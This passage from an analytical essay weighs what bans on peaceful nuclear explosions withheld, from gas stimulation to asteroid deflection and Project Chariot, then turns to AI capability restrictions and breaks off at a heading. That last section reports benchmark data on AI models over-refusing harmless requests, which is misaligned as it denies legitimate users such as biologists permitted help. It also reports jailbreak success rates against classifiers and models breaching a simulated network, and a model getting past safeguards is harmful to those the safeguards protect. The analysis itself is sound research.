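An even chance is too high an estimate for the CTBT. Companies had given up gas stimulation long before the treaty, so q was close to zero.

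### How fluid fracturing reached the same gas

The American oil company Stanolind first tried hydraulic fracturing in a Kansas gas field in 1947, and the technique became a commercial service in 1949. Sand in the fluid holds the cracks open after pumping stops. The early treatments were too small to do much for very dense rock. In 1968, the year after Gasbuggy, Pan American Petroleum carried out a far larger treatment in Oklahoma, using what engineers called massive hydraulic fracturing.

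From 1973 companies used it on thousands of wells in dense western sandstone, including wells in the San Juan Basin, where the AEC had fired Gasbuggy, and the Piceance Basin, the site of Rulison and Rio Blanco. A substitute was therefore arriving in the same basins just as the nuclear tests ended.

Shale took longer to develop. In the late 1990s Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, found that large volumes of thin, watery fluid worked well in the Barnett Shale near Fort Worth. Drillers then combined such treatments with wells that turn sideways to run through the gas-bearing layer. Federal research and a 1980 tax credit for gas from difficult rock also helped. The United States produced about 22 trillion cubic feet of gas in 1973 and about 38 trillion in 2023, when most of it came from shale and other dense rock.

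Heiss was therefore right that dense rock held decades of extra supply, but wrong to expect nuclear explosives to release it. The substitute also does harm, including methane leaks, contaminated water and earthquakes caused by underground disposal of waste fluid. These harms make S smaller than the industry's profits suggest. But they would have to be very large for several hundred thousand nuclear-fractured wells to have been the better choice, especially since each well would have left radioactive waste underground.

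### Oil shale, canals and copper

Morgenstern and Heiss made a bolder forecast about oil shale, concluding that the main American deposits, in the Green River Formation, would be recoverable "only by nuclear explosives to any significant extent." Read literally, the forecast has held up fairly well. Exxon abandoned a huge oil-shale project in Colorado in 1982, Unocal closed its plant in 1991, and nobody has built a large industry there since.

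The country lost much less than the $10 billion to $15 billion a year that they thought the shale might yield, because drivers could use fuel made from other oil. American crude oil output reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024, well above the 1970 peak of 9.6 million, largely because companies fractured other formations that already contained liquid oil. (People often call this "shale oil" too, but producing it doesn't require heating the rock.) An analyst who looked for a substitute only in the Green River deposits would set S at zero and greatly overstate the loss.

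The substitute for a sea-level canal came late and is less complete. Panama opened a larger set of locks in 2016, 46 years after the American canal commission reported, at a cost of more than $5 billion. In the meantime shippers used smaller vessels, longer routes and railways. The locks depend on fresh water from a lake, and a drought in 2023 forced the canal's operators to cut daily crossings by about a third. A sea-level canal would not have had that problem, so it would probably have been worth more than the locks. But that extra value has to be multiplied by the chance that engineers could have dug the canal safely with nuclear explosives, and the tests left that chance very uncertain.

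For copper, the substitute was already spreading during Plowshare. Mining companies pile low-grade ore on the surface, trickle acid through it and recover the metal from the liquid. They pay to dig up the ore, but they can control the flow of acid much better than they could in a chimney of rubble hundreds of feet down.

### Runaway wells and scientific uses

Sealing runaway gas wells looks like the strongest example of a real loss. At Pamuk, the second Soviet well closed with a nuclear explosive, engineers had already tried and failed several times to seal the leak by hydraulic fracturing from a slanted hole. Nordyke thinks the experience could be useful in a future emergency.

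Like a conventional relief well, the nuclear method needed a slanting hole drilled almost to the runaway well. Its main advantage was that the hole could be aimed less accurately. Soviet engineers believed that an explosion would close any well within 25 to 50 meters, depending on the size of the explosion, while a conventional relief well has to meet the runaway well so that crews can pump in heavy mud or cement. This advantage was valuable at Urtabulak because nobody had surveyed the lower part of the runaway well before losing control of it. Better surveying and instruments that detect steel pipe through rock have since removed much of this advantage.

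In 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked for 87 days before engineers capped it, and a relief well later sealed it permanently. Some commentators urged the US government to use a nuclear explosive instead. That would have required much of the same drilling as the relief well, so it might have saved little time.

In science, earthquakes are only a partial substitute for nuclear explosions. They give geologists free signals from great depths, but geologists can't choose where or when they happen. The long lines of Soviet nuclear explosions produced a survey that would be difficult to repeat. Researchers can still use its recordings without setting off new explosions.

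Physicists also wanted the large burst of neutrons that a nuclear explosion produces. Between 1962 and 1969, Plowshare supported five special explosions and additions to about ten weapons tests, partly to make element 114, which theorists expected to be unusually stable, but all of these attempts failed. Physicists at Dubna in Russia made the element in the late 1990s by firing calcium at plutonium in a particle accelerator. Nordyke still sees a possible use for paired explosions in a water-filled cavity, in which the second would bombard short-lived elements made by the first, but he expects nuclear reactors to do better for ordinary quantities.

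### Asteroid deflection

Soviet weapons scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, discussed using nuclear explosions to control asteroids at a conference in November 1965. Asteroid control is probably the strongest remaining argument that a complete ban could mean giving up a large benefit.

The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 meters wide, gave engineers a real object to plan for. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024, and its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 peaked at about 3 percent the following February. Further observations soon ruled that out, but the chance that it would hit the Moon rose to about 4 percent. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta from a 2032 Lunar Impact* that a lunar collision would release energy equal to 6.5 million tons of TNT. In the worst cases, the debris could expose satellites near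 Earth to as many meteoroid impacts in a short time as they would ordinarily face in years, perhaps a decade. They estimated a chance of about 1 percent that the asteroid would hit the Moon at a spot that would send more than a tenth of the escaping debris to Earth.

*Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear devices with the main substitute, a heavy spacecraft that rams the asteroid. The nuclear device would explode above the surface, and its radiation would vaporize a thin layer of rock. The escaping vapor would push the asteroid the other way. Controllers could adjust the push during the mission by changing the height of the explosion. The device could also speed the asteroid up or slow it down, while a ramming spacecraft can usually only slow it. In the worst case, the spacecraft would therefore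 have to shift YR4's path by the full 2,628 kilometers of the collision zone, while the nuclear device would have to shift it by only half that distance.

Even a gentle push can accidentally break an asteroid apart, so as a rule of thumb engineers keep the change in speed below 10 percent of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed at which loose material escapes its gravity. For a typical estimate of YR4's mass, escape velocity is 3.36 centimeters per second, so the limit is about 0.34 centimeters per second. In the worst case, the required push in November 2028 would be 0.22 centimeters per second for a spacecraft and 0.11 for a nuclear device. The required push grows quickly after that, and would pass the limit in March 2029 for the spacecraft and around the end of November 2029 for the nuclear device. Barbee and colleagues concluded that deflection looked impractical by either method.

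The alternative was to break asteroid YR4 into widely scattered pieces no larger than 10 meters. As a rule of thumb, this requires changing the asteroid's speed by at least ten times its escape velocity. Nuclear missions could launch between late 2029 and late 2031, but there was a substitute in ramming missions, which could launch between April 2030 and April 2032.

It would not exist for a much larger asteroid. The required spacecraft mass is

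m = 10 × V_escape × M ÷ (β × v)

where M is the asteroid's mass, v the speed of the collision and β the extra push from rock thrown out of the crater. At 10 kilometers per second, with no extra push (β = 1), a spacecraft would need a mass of about 8 metric tons to destroy the typical YR4. Escape velocity grows in proportion to an asteroid's width and mass with the cube of its width, so m grows with the fourth power. An asteroid ten times as wide would need a spacecraft of about 83,000 metric tons, which no rocket could launch. Large asteroids are harder to break up with nuclear devices too, but a device carries far more energy for its weight.

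With years of warning, engineers could push a large asteroid gently instead of using a nuclear explosive. Barbee and Atchison also studied ion beams, in which a spacecraft flies beside the asteroid and pushes it with a stream of charged particles. The loss from a nuclear ban therefore occurs mainly when the asteroid is large or the warning is short.

For asteroid 2024 YR4, the best substitute was a telescope. In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's path by a factor of 32 (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). The asteroid should pass 22,900 kilometers from the Moon's center in 2032, give or take 800. NASA (2026) had put the chance of a lunar collision at 4.3 percent before those observations and then ruled it out. Farnocchia (2026) reports in *Thermophysical characterization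 of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the asteroid can't hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

The treaties would not necessarily stop a nuclear mission against another asteroid. The LTBT bans nuclear explosions in space, but the nuclear powers still have warheads and might agree to set the ban aside in an emergency. The more likely loss comes from never having rehearsed such a mission and from governments arguing about it for too long. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes a fictional scenario, used in a training exercise, in which spacecraft sent to ram an asteroid accidentally break off part of it. Nuclear devices were unavailable in the scenario because governments had not settled the controversy over them in time.

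Made-up numbers can illustrate what such delays might cost. If the yearly chance of an asteroid that only a nuclear device could stop is 1 in 100,000, and it would do $50 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $500 million a year. If the treaties lower the chance of a successful mission by 10 percentage points, their expected cost is $50 million a year. Governments could avoid much of that cost by agreeing on an emergency procedure in advance, without allowing any peaceful explosions on Earth.

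### What later writers concluded

Soon after joining the AEC in 1971, James Schlesinger objected that peaceful explosions could matter to the economy only if companies used them widely, and that wide use would mean many sites, each of which could leak radioactivity near someone's home. Nordyke came to regard this as the fundamental problem. The objection is strong for gas wells and storage caverns but hardly applies to a runaway well or an asteroid, where a single explosion could be worth a great deal.

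Writers disagree more about the technology's merits. Franklin Long's *Peaceful nuclear explosions* (1976) concluded that, despite much American effort, nobody had yet shown that the technology was useful, and that continued work on it was hindering a complete test ban. Trevor Findlay's 1990 history, *Nuclear Dynamite*, calls the enterprise a fiasco in its subtitle. Nordyke, by contrast, calls the technology promising and describes the public risk from oil stimulation and seismic sounding as minimal.

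Part of this disagreement comes from timing. Long's article appeared in October 1976, a few weeks before the first explosion at Neva, which gave the best gas result of either program. Soviet officials also published little about their work until the late 1980s. Nordyke had the Soviet results but little information about costs. Long's narrower claim, that the American program had not shown a useful application, is still the better supported of the two.

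They also disagree about why the American program failed. The Department of Energy's history describes gas stimulation as the most promising use, but says nobody could prove that the country's energy needs justified such elaborate procedures. Scott Kaufman's 2013 history, *Project Plowshare*, puts more weight on politics, including pressure for a test ban, a shortage of government money and a broad coalition of opponents. Pell stresses costs and liabilities that private companies would not accept. If the technology was uneconomic, V in the formula was low and little was lost, but if politics stopped a useful technology, V may have been high and some of the loss was real, even though arms control caused only part of it.

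Hindsight can make the loss look too small or too large. Hydraulic fracturing took about half a century to get from the Kansas experiment to its success in shale, while nuclear stimulation had three tests in six years. In 1976 an official of the federal energy research agency said only that the nuclear method was not commercially attractive "at its present stage." More work might have made the explosives cheaper and the gas cleaner, but it might also have delayed fluid fracturing by diverting money and engineers from it.

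Officials in 1974 didn't know how well fluid fracturing would work. In the invented gas-well example, suppose they had given it an even chance of earning $600,000 a well or nothing. The expected loss from a ban would then have been half of $37,500, or $18,750 a well. That is the fair figure for judging a decision made in 1974, although the actual loss was probably close to zero.

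## Who bore the costs and what non-nuclear states were promised

A ban that forgoes almost no benefit in total can still treat some countries unfairly. The governments with the strongest complaint were those that gave up nuclear explosives under the NPT partly because the nuclear powers offered to carry out any useful peaceful explosions for them. People who lived near the proposed craters and wells worried instead about the risks they would bear if an explosion went ahead.

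### The offer in Article V

In Article V of the NPT, every member agreed to take "appropriate measures" so that countries without nuclear weapons could get the potential benefits of peaceful explosions. Suppliers had to treat these countries equally, charge them as little as possible for the explosives, and charge nothing for research and development. The countries could deal directly with a nuclear power or go through an international body. Governments were to start negotiating the details as soon as possible after the treaty took effect in 1970.

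*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) traces the origins of the treaty's article on peaceful explosions. Shaker was a member of Egypt's delegation at the Geneva talks, where the United States first raised the subject in August 1966. In March 1967 the United States proposed that nuclear powers carry out explosions for other countries while keeping control of the devices, so that a country could get a harbor, for example, without learning how to build a bomb.

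The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 mentioned sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions only in the preamble. Most other delegations were dissatisfied. They saw the offer as compensation for giving up all nuclear explosives and wanted a firm commitment. In September Mexico drafted an article that put the duty on the nuclear powers. Britain objected that it might then have to develop the technology for other countries even if it had neither the wish nor the money to do so. The January 1968 draft therefore put the duty on every party but required them only "to co-operate." India complained that this obliged nobody to provide anything. Mexico then won the stronger final wording, which the American delegate said bound the parties "explicitly and emphatically."

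Two years later the AEC described the commitment to Congress in much weaker terms, noting that Article V did not define "appropriate measures," require work on any particular use, or set a deadline. American officials also held that the article covered only fully developed techniques sold commercially, so no country could demand an experiment. The promised low price applied only to the explosive, and foreign customers would also have had to pay for the rest of the service, such as transporting the device and placing it in the ground.

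The LTBT's debris rule was already an obstacle to the most ambitious uses, digging canals and harbors. The United States had promised, according to the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee, to consult other governments about amending the treaty if a practical project came along, but no amendment followed.

Article V was also meant to remove the excuse for national programs, since a country that could hire a nuclear-armed state would not need explosives of its own. The committee saw in 1974 that this could backfire if the superpowers promoted nuclear digging, because other governments might conclude that it was too valuable to leave to the superpowers.

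### The office in Vienna and its one mission

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, was responsible for organizing the service. It held five technical meetings on peaceful explosions between 1970 and 1976 and opened an office for such explosions in January 1975. India presented the results of its 1974 explosion at the meeting held that month.

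The IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995) reports that the agency's governors did not set up an advisory group on the agreement that Article V called for until June 1975. The group met until August 1977 and produced a list of principles and four possible legal forms for the agreement. It had not met again by 1995, and governments never concluded the agreement.

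Egypt came closest to becoming a customer. Its planners wanted to bring Mediterranean water to the Qattara Depression, a huge basin below sea level in the Western Desert. The water would drive turbines on the way down, then evaporate, making room for more. Friedrich Bassler, a German engineer, proposed blasting a channel with about 200 nuclear explosives of at least a megaton each. The IAEA sent a fact-finding mission in 1976 at Egypt's invitation, but Egypt never asked for any explosions.

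A rough calculation shows what Egypt might have gained. Suppose the new lake covered 12,000 square kilometers and lost 1.5 meters of water a year to evaporation. About 570 cubic meters of seawater would then have to flow in every second to keep the lake level steady. If the water fell 60 meters, the turbines could produce at most about 340 megawatts:

1,000 kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 570 m³/s × 60 m ≈ 340 million watts

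That is about a sixth of the capacity of the Aswan High Dam, which Egypt had completed in 1970. The explosives in Bassler's plan would also have exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in the American-Soviet treaty of May 1976, which applied to explosions carried out for other countries too.

Thailand, which joined the NPT in 1972, considered a canal across its southern peninsula that would let ships avoid the Strait of Malacca. In 1973 American engineers studied the canal for a Thai businessman, with help from the Livermore laboratory, and included nuclear digging as an option. The peninsula is narrow and borders Burma and Malaysia, so keeping the debris inside Thailand would have been very hard. Thai governments have discussed a canal for decades since without building one by any method, which suggests that the lack of nuclear explosives was not the main problem.

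No nuclear power ever set off a peaceful explosion in another country. As of 1995, the IAEA had not received a request for one and did not know of any made directly to a nuclear power. There is therefore no known case of a country asking for the promised service and being refused.

The members of the NPT never repealed Article V. In the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000), they affirmed that the article's provisions on peaceful explosions "are to be interpreted in the light of" the CTBT. This reading left no peaceful explosions to supply, even though the CTBT's ban was not yet in force. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records that in 2010 the members committed all states to refrain from any nuclear explosion until the CTBT takes effect.

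### Brazil and Argentina claim the right to their own explosions

Latin American governments opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from their region, for signature in February 1967. Article 18 lets members carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons," as long as they respect the rest of the treaty. When Brazil and Argentina signed, both declared that the article gave them the right to carry out such explosions by their own means.

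The United States, Mexico and others disagreed, citing Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and has characteristics suited to war. They argued that every known nuclear explosive met that definition, so members could not build one until someone invented a kind that was useless as a weapon. The Brazilian reading fits the wording of Article 18 better, because the other reading makes the phrase about similar devices almost meaningless. But the Brazilian reading would have allowed any member to build a bomb under a treaty meant to prevent that.

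The dispute had little immediate effect because the treaty did not yet bind either country. Argentina had not ratified it, and Brazil had not waived the conditions for its entry into force, according to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018). Both countries also rejected the NPT as discriminatory. When governments discussed an international explosion service under the IAEA, Brazil wanted it open to all agency members and said that countries that used it should keep the right to make and detonate their own devices.

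Brazil had reasons beyond canal building for wanting the right to peaceful explosions. That right "became a question of principle to Brazil," according to Wrobel's *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, and the government also wanted to master every stage of nuclear fuel production and keep its options open. Dunlap, a historian of both countries' programs, found that their leaders made expensive bets on nuclear energy as a basis for industrial development. To them, a rule that let rich countries explore a new technology while poorer ones waited for a service looked like a way to keep the poorer ones dependent.

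India made a similar argument. In 1967 its delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, conceded that peaceful explosives and nuclear weapons used the same technology, but denied that this justified withholding it only from countries that had no such weapons. In 1975 NPT members offered explosion services to countries outside the treaty as well, hoping to discourage them from building their own devices. India replied that the arrangement would give the nuclear powers a permanent monopoly on the technology.

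Brazil and Argentina eventually gave up the right they had claimed. In a 1991 agreement, they banned peaceful nuclear explosions on the grounds that nobody could technically distinguish the devices from weapons, which was essentially the argument they had rejected in 1967. They also set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. By 1991, elected governments had replaced the military regimes in both countries, and interest in peaceful explosions had faded everywhere. The terms were also equal, since each country gave up the same right and inspected the other. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

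### Whether it matters that the promise was worth little

The usual reply to these complaints is that the nuclear powers withheld almost nothing of value. In 1985, NPT members themselves agreed that nobody had demonstrated the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

Countries that joined the NPT did get help with other nuclear technology under Article IV. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, reports that the IAEA's yearly spending on such assistance grew from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. That is about 50 percent more growth than inflation, population and the agency's larger membership can explain. The money pays for work such as cancer treatment and pest control, which helps far more people than a nuclear-dug harbor would have. Developing countries still complain that export controls violate their rights, but Goodman finds little evidence that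 they do. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, so this is the view of a former official of a major supplier country.

The reply is a good answer to a country that claims to have lost money, but a weaker one to the charge of a broken promise, because a promise has to be judged partly by what people believed when they made the deal. In 1968 American officials were still promoting peaceful explosions and spending public money on them. A government that accepted the offer in partial exchange for giving up nuclear explosives could reasonably feel misled when the offer turned out to be worthless.

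The American offer of 1967 applied only if the technology proved practical, and Article V promised only "potential" benefits, so the nuclear powers did not break the treaty merely by supplying nothing. Their record on the negotiations is harder to defend, because these were to start as soon as possible and never got beyond an advisory group. Most members, however, gave up little in exchange for the promised benefits, because they had never planned to build nuclear explosives.

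The complaint about unequal status does not depend on how useful the explosions were. The Soviet Union carried out most of its 122 peaceful explosions after the NPT took effect, while the treaty barred its non-nuclear members from carrying out any. Even if the Soviet explosions were a poor investment, that would not explain why only nuclear powers were allowed to make it. The better justification for the ban is the proliferation risk of a country's first explosion. This security argument is sound, but it accepts the inequality that India and Brazil objected to.

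The CTBT addresses this part of the complaint better than Article V did, because it bans peaceful explosions for everyone. The larger inequality would remain, because the nuclear powers would still keep their weapons.

### Project Chariot

People living nearby would have had the most to lose if governments had allowed more peaceful explosions. In 1958 the AEC chose Ogotoruk Creek, on the northwest coast of Alaska, for its first harbor to be dug with nuclear explosives. The site was about 30 miles from Point Hope, an Iñupiat village of some 300 people who lived by hunting caribou, seals and whales. The first plan for the harbor, Project Chariot, called for explosives totaling about 2.4 megatons.

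The economic case soon collapsed. Alaskan business leaders pointed out that ice would close the harbor for most of the year and that the nearest coal worth exporting was far away. The AEC then cut the plan to 280 kilotons and presented it as an experiment in digging craters. The villagers would still have faced the fallout, but without the prospect of a useful harbor.

The AEC did not consult Point Hope when it chose the site. The village council voted unanimously against the project in November 1959, and the following March AEC officials came to explain it. According to Dan O'Neill's history of the project, *The Firecracker Boys* (1994), the officials told the villagers that nuclear tests had never injured anyone. But in 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific had burned Marshall Islanders and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The villagers recorded the meeting, and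 in 1961 they wrote to President Kennedy to object.

Biologists whom the AEC had hired to study the area found a more specific danger in the local food chain. Arctic lichens have no roots and take their nutrients from the air, so they collect fallout. Caribou eat lichens all winter, and the Iñupiat ate caribou. As a result, Arctic hunters already carried more radioactive cesium from distant weapons tests than other Americans did, even though less fallout landed in the Arctic. An estimate based on average fallout or an average American diet would have badly understated their risk.

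The AEC shelved Chariot in August 1962, a month after the Sedan test in Nevada had provided much of the cratering data it wanted. No treaty stopped the project, but the LTBT made it hard to revive because Soviet territory was less than 200 miles away. In the summer of 1962, government scientists also brought radioactive material to the site, including soil contaminated by Sedan, to study how it moved in water. They buried the remains there without telling the villagers, who found out in 1992 after O'Neill came across the records. The government removed the soil the next year.

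Chariot was one of many such plans. *The Off-Site Plowshare and Vela Uniform Programs* (Beck, Edwards and King, 2011) lists eight other nuclear harbors that American planners considered but never took beyond early studies. Six were in Alaska, including Nome and Point Barrow. Planners preferred remote places because an accident there would expose fewer people to radiation. But the people who lived there often depended on local animals and water, and had little political influence.

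A proposed dam at Clear Creek in Arizona shows that a nuclear project could also be a poor bargain for the public as a whole. Beck and colleagues report that engineers estimated quarrying rock for the dam would cost $9.4 million with a nuclear explosive and $7.7 million by ordinary means. The nuclear method would also have risked putting tritium in the water.

### People near the other explosions

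Sedan spread fallout as far as Iowa. In 1990 Congress created payments of $50,000 for people in parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and developed certain cancers. The qualifying dates include July 1962, the month of Sedan, but Iowans have never been eligible. Most people exposed to Sedan's fallout can never know whether it harmed them, because it is almost impossible to prove that the test caused any one person's cancer.

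Fallout also crossed borders. Shaker notes that monitoring stations in Canada detected radioactivity from the Schooner test in 1968. The amounts were small, but Canadians had no say in the test and nothing to gain from it. The planned sea-level canal in Panama would have forced about 30,000 people to move, many of them from Indigenous communities in the rainforest.

People in the Soviet Union usually had even less say. In 1971 a nuclear explosion for a seismic survey near the village of Galkino, northeast of Moscow, leaked radioactive gas and water beside a river. Before the 1979 explosion in the Yunkom coal mine, officials moved the townspeople out for the day and called it a civil defense drill. Even if the explosion made the mine safer, the miners had no chance to weigh that benefit against the danger.

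The AEC and the Soviet atomic ministry wanted their programs to succeed, and the people at risk were often remote or uninformed. Harm from an explosion could be as hard to see as the lost benefits of a canal that was never built, which made it easier for officials to permit too much. These cases complicate the idea that officials restrict too much because the public sees accidents but not lost benefits.

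A ban mostly hurt people who would have lived far from the explosions. They included gas companies, shipping lines, weapons scientists who had hoped to build a civilian industry, and customers who might have paid slightly less for fuel or freight. Governments such as Brazil's and India's lost a claim to equal treatment, but the officials who made that claim would rarely have lived next to the craters. A government could win the right to blast a canal while its own villagers lost their homes.

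In principle, the people who gained from a project could have paid those it endangered. Chariot had no paying customers, so taxpayers would have had to fund any compensation. Tolls from a canal through Panama might have covered it, but the Mathematica study included no money for the families who would have to leave.

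## What AI capability restrictions withhold today

AI companies can restrict a dangerous ability at almost any stage of a model's development and use. They can leave hazardous material out of the training data, delay the model's release, make it refuse requests, screen conversations, vet users, or keep its discoveries secret. Governments can order or request some of these measures, and also limit which countries can buy advanced AI chips. Each measure stops different people from doing something useful, and researchers have measured some of these losses much better than others.

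| Restriction | What it blocks | Who may lose | What an analyst can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Requests that look dangerous | Biologists, students and security workers | Share of harmless requests refused |
| Trusted access | A strong ability, for anyone the company has not vetted | Small organizations and independent researchers | Who is left out, and for how long |
| Withheld or delayed models | Everything a new model does better than existing ones | All its would-be users | Length of the delay and the model's advantage over others |
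| Filtered training data | Knowledge of a hazardous subject | Researchers in that subject | Test scores with and without the data |
| Unpublished findings | Methods and results | Outside researchers and defenders | Very little, from outside |

Many of the newest restrictions are meant to prevent computer attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and no one was defending the network. In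 biology, the fear is that a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen.

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and a vaccine researcher has to understand how a virus infects people.

### Refusals and filters

Classifiers, the programs that screen conversations, score each request or answer for danger and block anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more people with innocent questions.

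Researchers usually measure over-refusal by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, such as how to "kill" a running computer program. Meta's Llama 2 model, used with the safety instructions Meta supplied, refused 38 percent outright. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used AI to produce 80,000 such questions for *OR-Bench* and tested dozens of models on a selection of them, along with questions that a model should refuse. The models that refused the most harmful questions tended to refuse the most harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

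Results for computer security were more encouraging than that correlation, which might suggest that every gain in safety reduces usefulness. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta gave models 750 harmless requests that resembled requests for help with a cyberattack. Most models refused fewer than 15 percent, but Code Llama 70B refused about 70 percent. This wide gap suggests that many refusals came from crude training that a developer could improve.

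All of these models are now very old, and the questions were chosen to provoke mistakes, so the percentages don't show how often models wrongly refuse requests in ordinary use. A developer has to examine real conversations to measure that.

Anthropic has measured how often its classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons also refuse harmless requests. An early version refused too many to be practical. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It cut the success rate of computer-generated attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. It also added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues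 (2026) described a much cheaper successor that refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

Even with a rate that low, a small group can be wrongly refused often enough to cause serious problems. Suppose that users send a million harmless requests, 10,000 of them from biologists, and the classifier blocks 500. The overall rate is 0.05 percent. But if 400 of the blocked requests come from biologists, because their questions look the most dangerous, their rate is 4 percent. A biologist who asks 25 questions a day would be refused about once a day, while other users would almost never be refused. These numbers are invented, but some concentration of refusals among certain users is almost unavoidable because the classifiers look for particular subjects. A company could measure it by reporting refusal rates by profession or subject.

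Even a refusal rate for biologists would leave out what they did after a refusal. Some would lose a few minutes rephrasing the question, opening a textbook or using another company's model, while others would give up on an experiment. The forgone benefit depends on how many people fall into each group, and none of these studies followed people after a refusal.

By Anthropic's own account, over-refusal remained a problem in Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards, covering computer security among other subjects, that are "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad." Anthropic cited the complaints as evidence that its protection was strong, so it had little reason to invent them. But the complaints don't show how often the model refused legitimate requests.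 People who complain may be unusually heavy users, and many others may have switched to a different model without complaining.

### Access for vetted users

Trusted access is meant to avoid some of these wrongful refusals. A request to find a way into a server looks the same whether it comes from the server's owner or a thief, so the company checks the user instead of judging the request.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability by OpenAI's own standard. In April, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and software developers for defensive work but kept it from the public.

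When only vetted testers can use an AI model, other people still get some of the benefit. If a tester uses the model to find a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker fixes it, the next update protects a small hospital that never had access. But testers are unlikely to examine software the hospital wrote for itself or notice that its network is badly set up. The loss is therefore greatest for organizations with unusual systems and few security staff, which may also be the least able to pass vetting.

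Delay matters more here than it would for most products. OpenAI announced the limits on Astra less than a week after signing the open letter about defenders having a window of months to prepare. If the window was that short, a defender who waited three months for access could have lost much of it. Attackers would also have had to wait, unless they had another model that was good enough.

To estimate the loss, an analyst would need to know how many legitimate applicants a company turned away, how long the others waited for access, and how many flaws they then found. The total number of flaws would overstate the benefit of access, because people would have found some of them anyway with ordinary tools or weaker models.

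### Removing hazardous material from training data

Researchers have tested the drawbacks of filtering training data more carefully than those of any other restriction, because they can train two models that differ only in their data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. They removed biology documents that could help someone cause harm. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag possible documents, and in some versions a classifier then examined those more closely.

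The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the hazardous material, but just as well on tests of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. Its effect was hard to undo, even with further training on as many as 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. However, the models could still use hazardous information that a user supplied. A virologist or a criminal who had the relevant papers could therefore recover part of what the filter had removed by giving them to the model.

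Anthropic's experiments gave a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data, and its score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing alone would earn 25 percent, so the score above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They saw no significant loss in general knowledge, mathematics or programming, but the filtering gave little protection because two-thirds of the measured harmful knowledge remained.

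Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one method and tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score on hazardous biology fell from about 64 percent to 31 percent, close to guessing, while its score on a broad exam covering 57 subjects fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. But its scores in virology and computer security, two of those subjects, dropped much further. Averaging across all the subjects mostly obscures these losses, just as an average refusal rate obscures the experience of biologists.

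The loss is most direct in models trained on genes instead of text. Evo 2, which Brixi and colleagues described in 2025, learned patterns in DNA from a huge range of living things. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, to avoid helping anyone design a dangerous virus. As intended, the model does poorly on the genes of human viruses. A researcher who wants to predict how such a virus will mutate, perhaps to update a vaccine, needs another model or slower laboratory work. Evo 2 is free to download, so a well-equipped laboratory can train it further on the missing viruses. That reduces the loss to legitimate researchers but also makes the restriction easier for others to undo.

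The experiments on text models suggest that most users lose little from filtering. Test scores can't measure what the remaining users lose, such as the useful experiments a virologist would have planned with a better-informed model. The models were also small. A much larger one may infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, in which case filtering would withhold less from everyone, including criminals.

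### Models that a government stops

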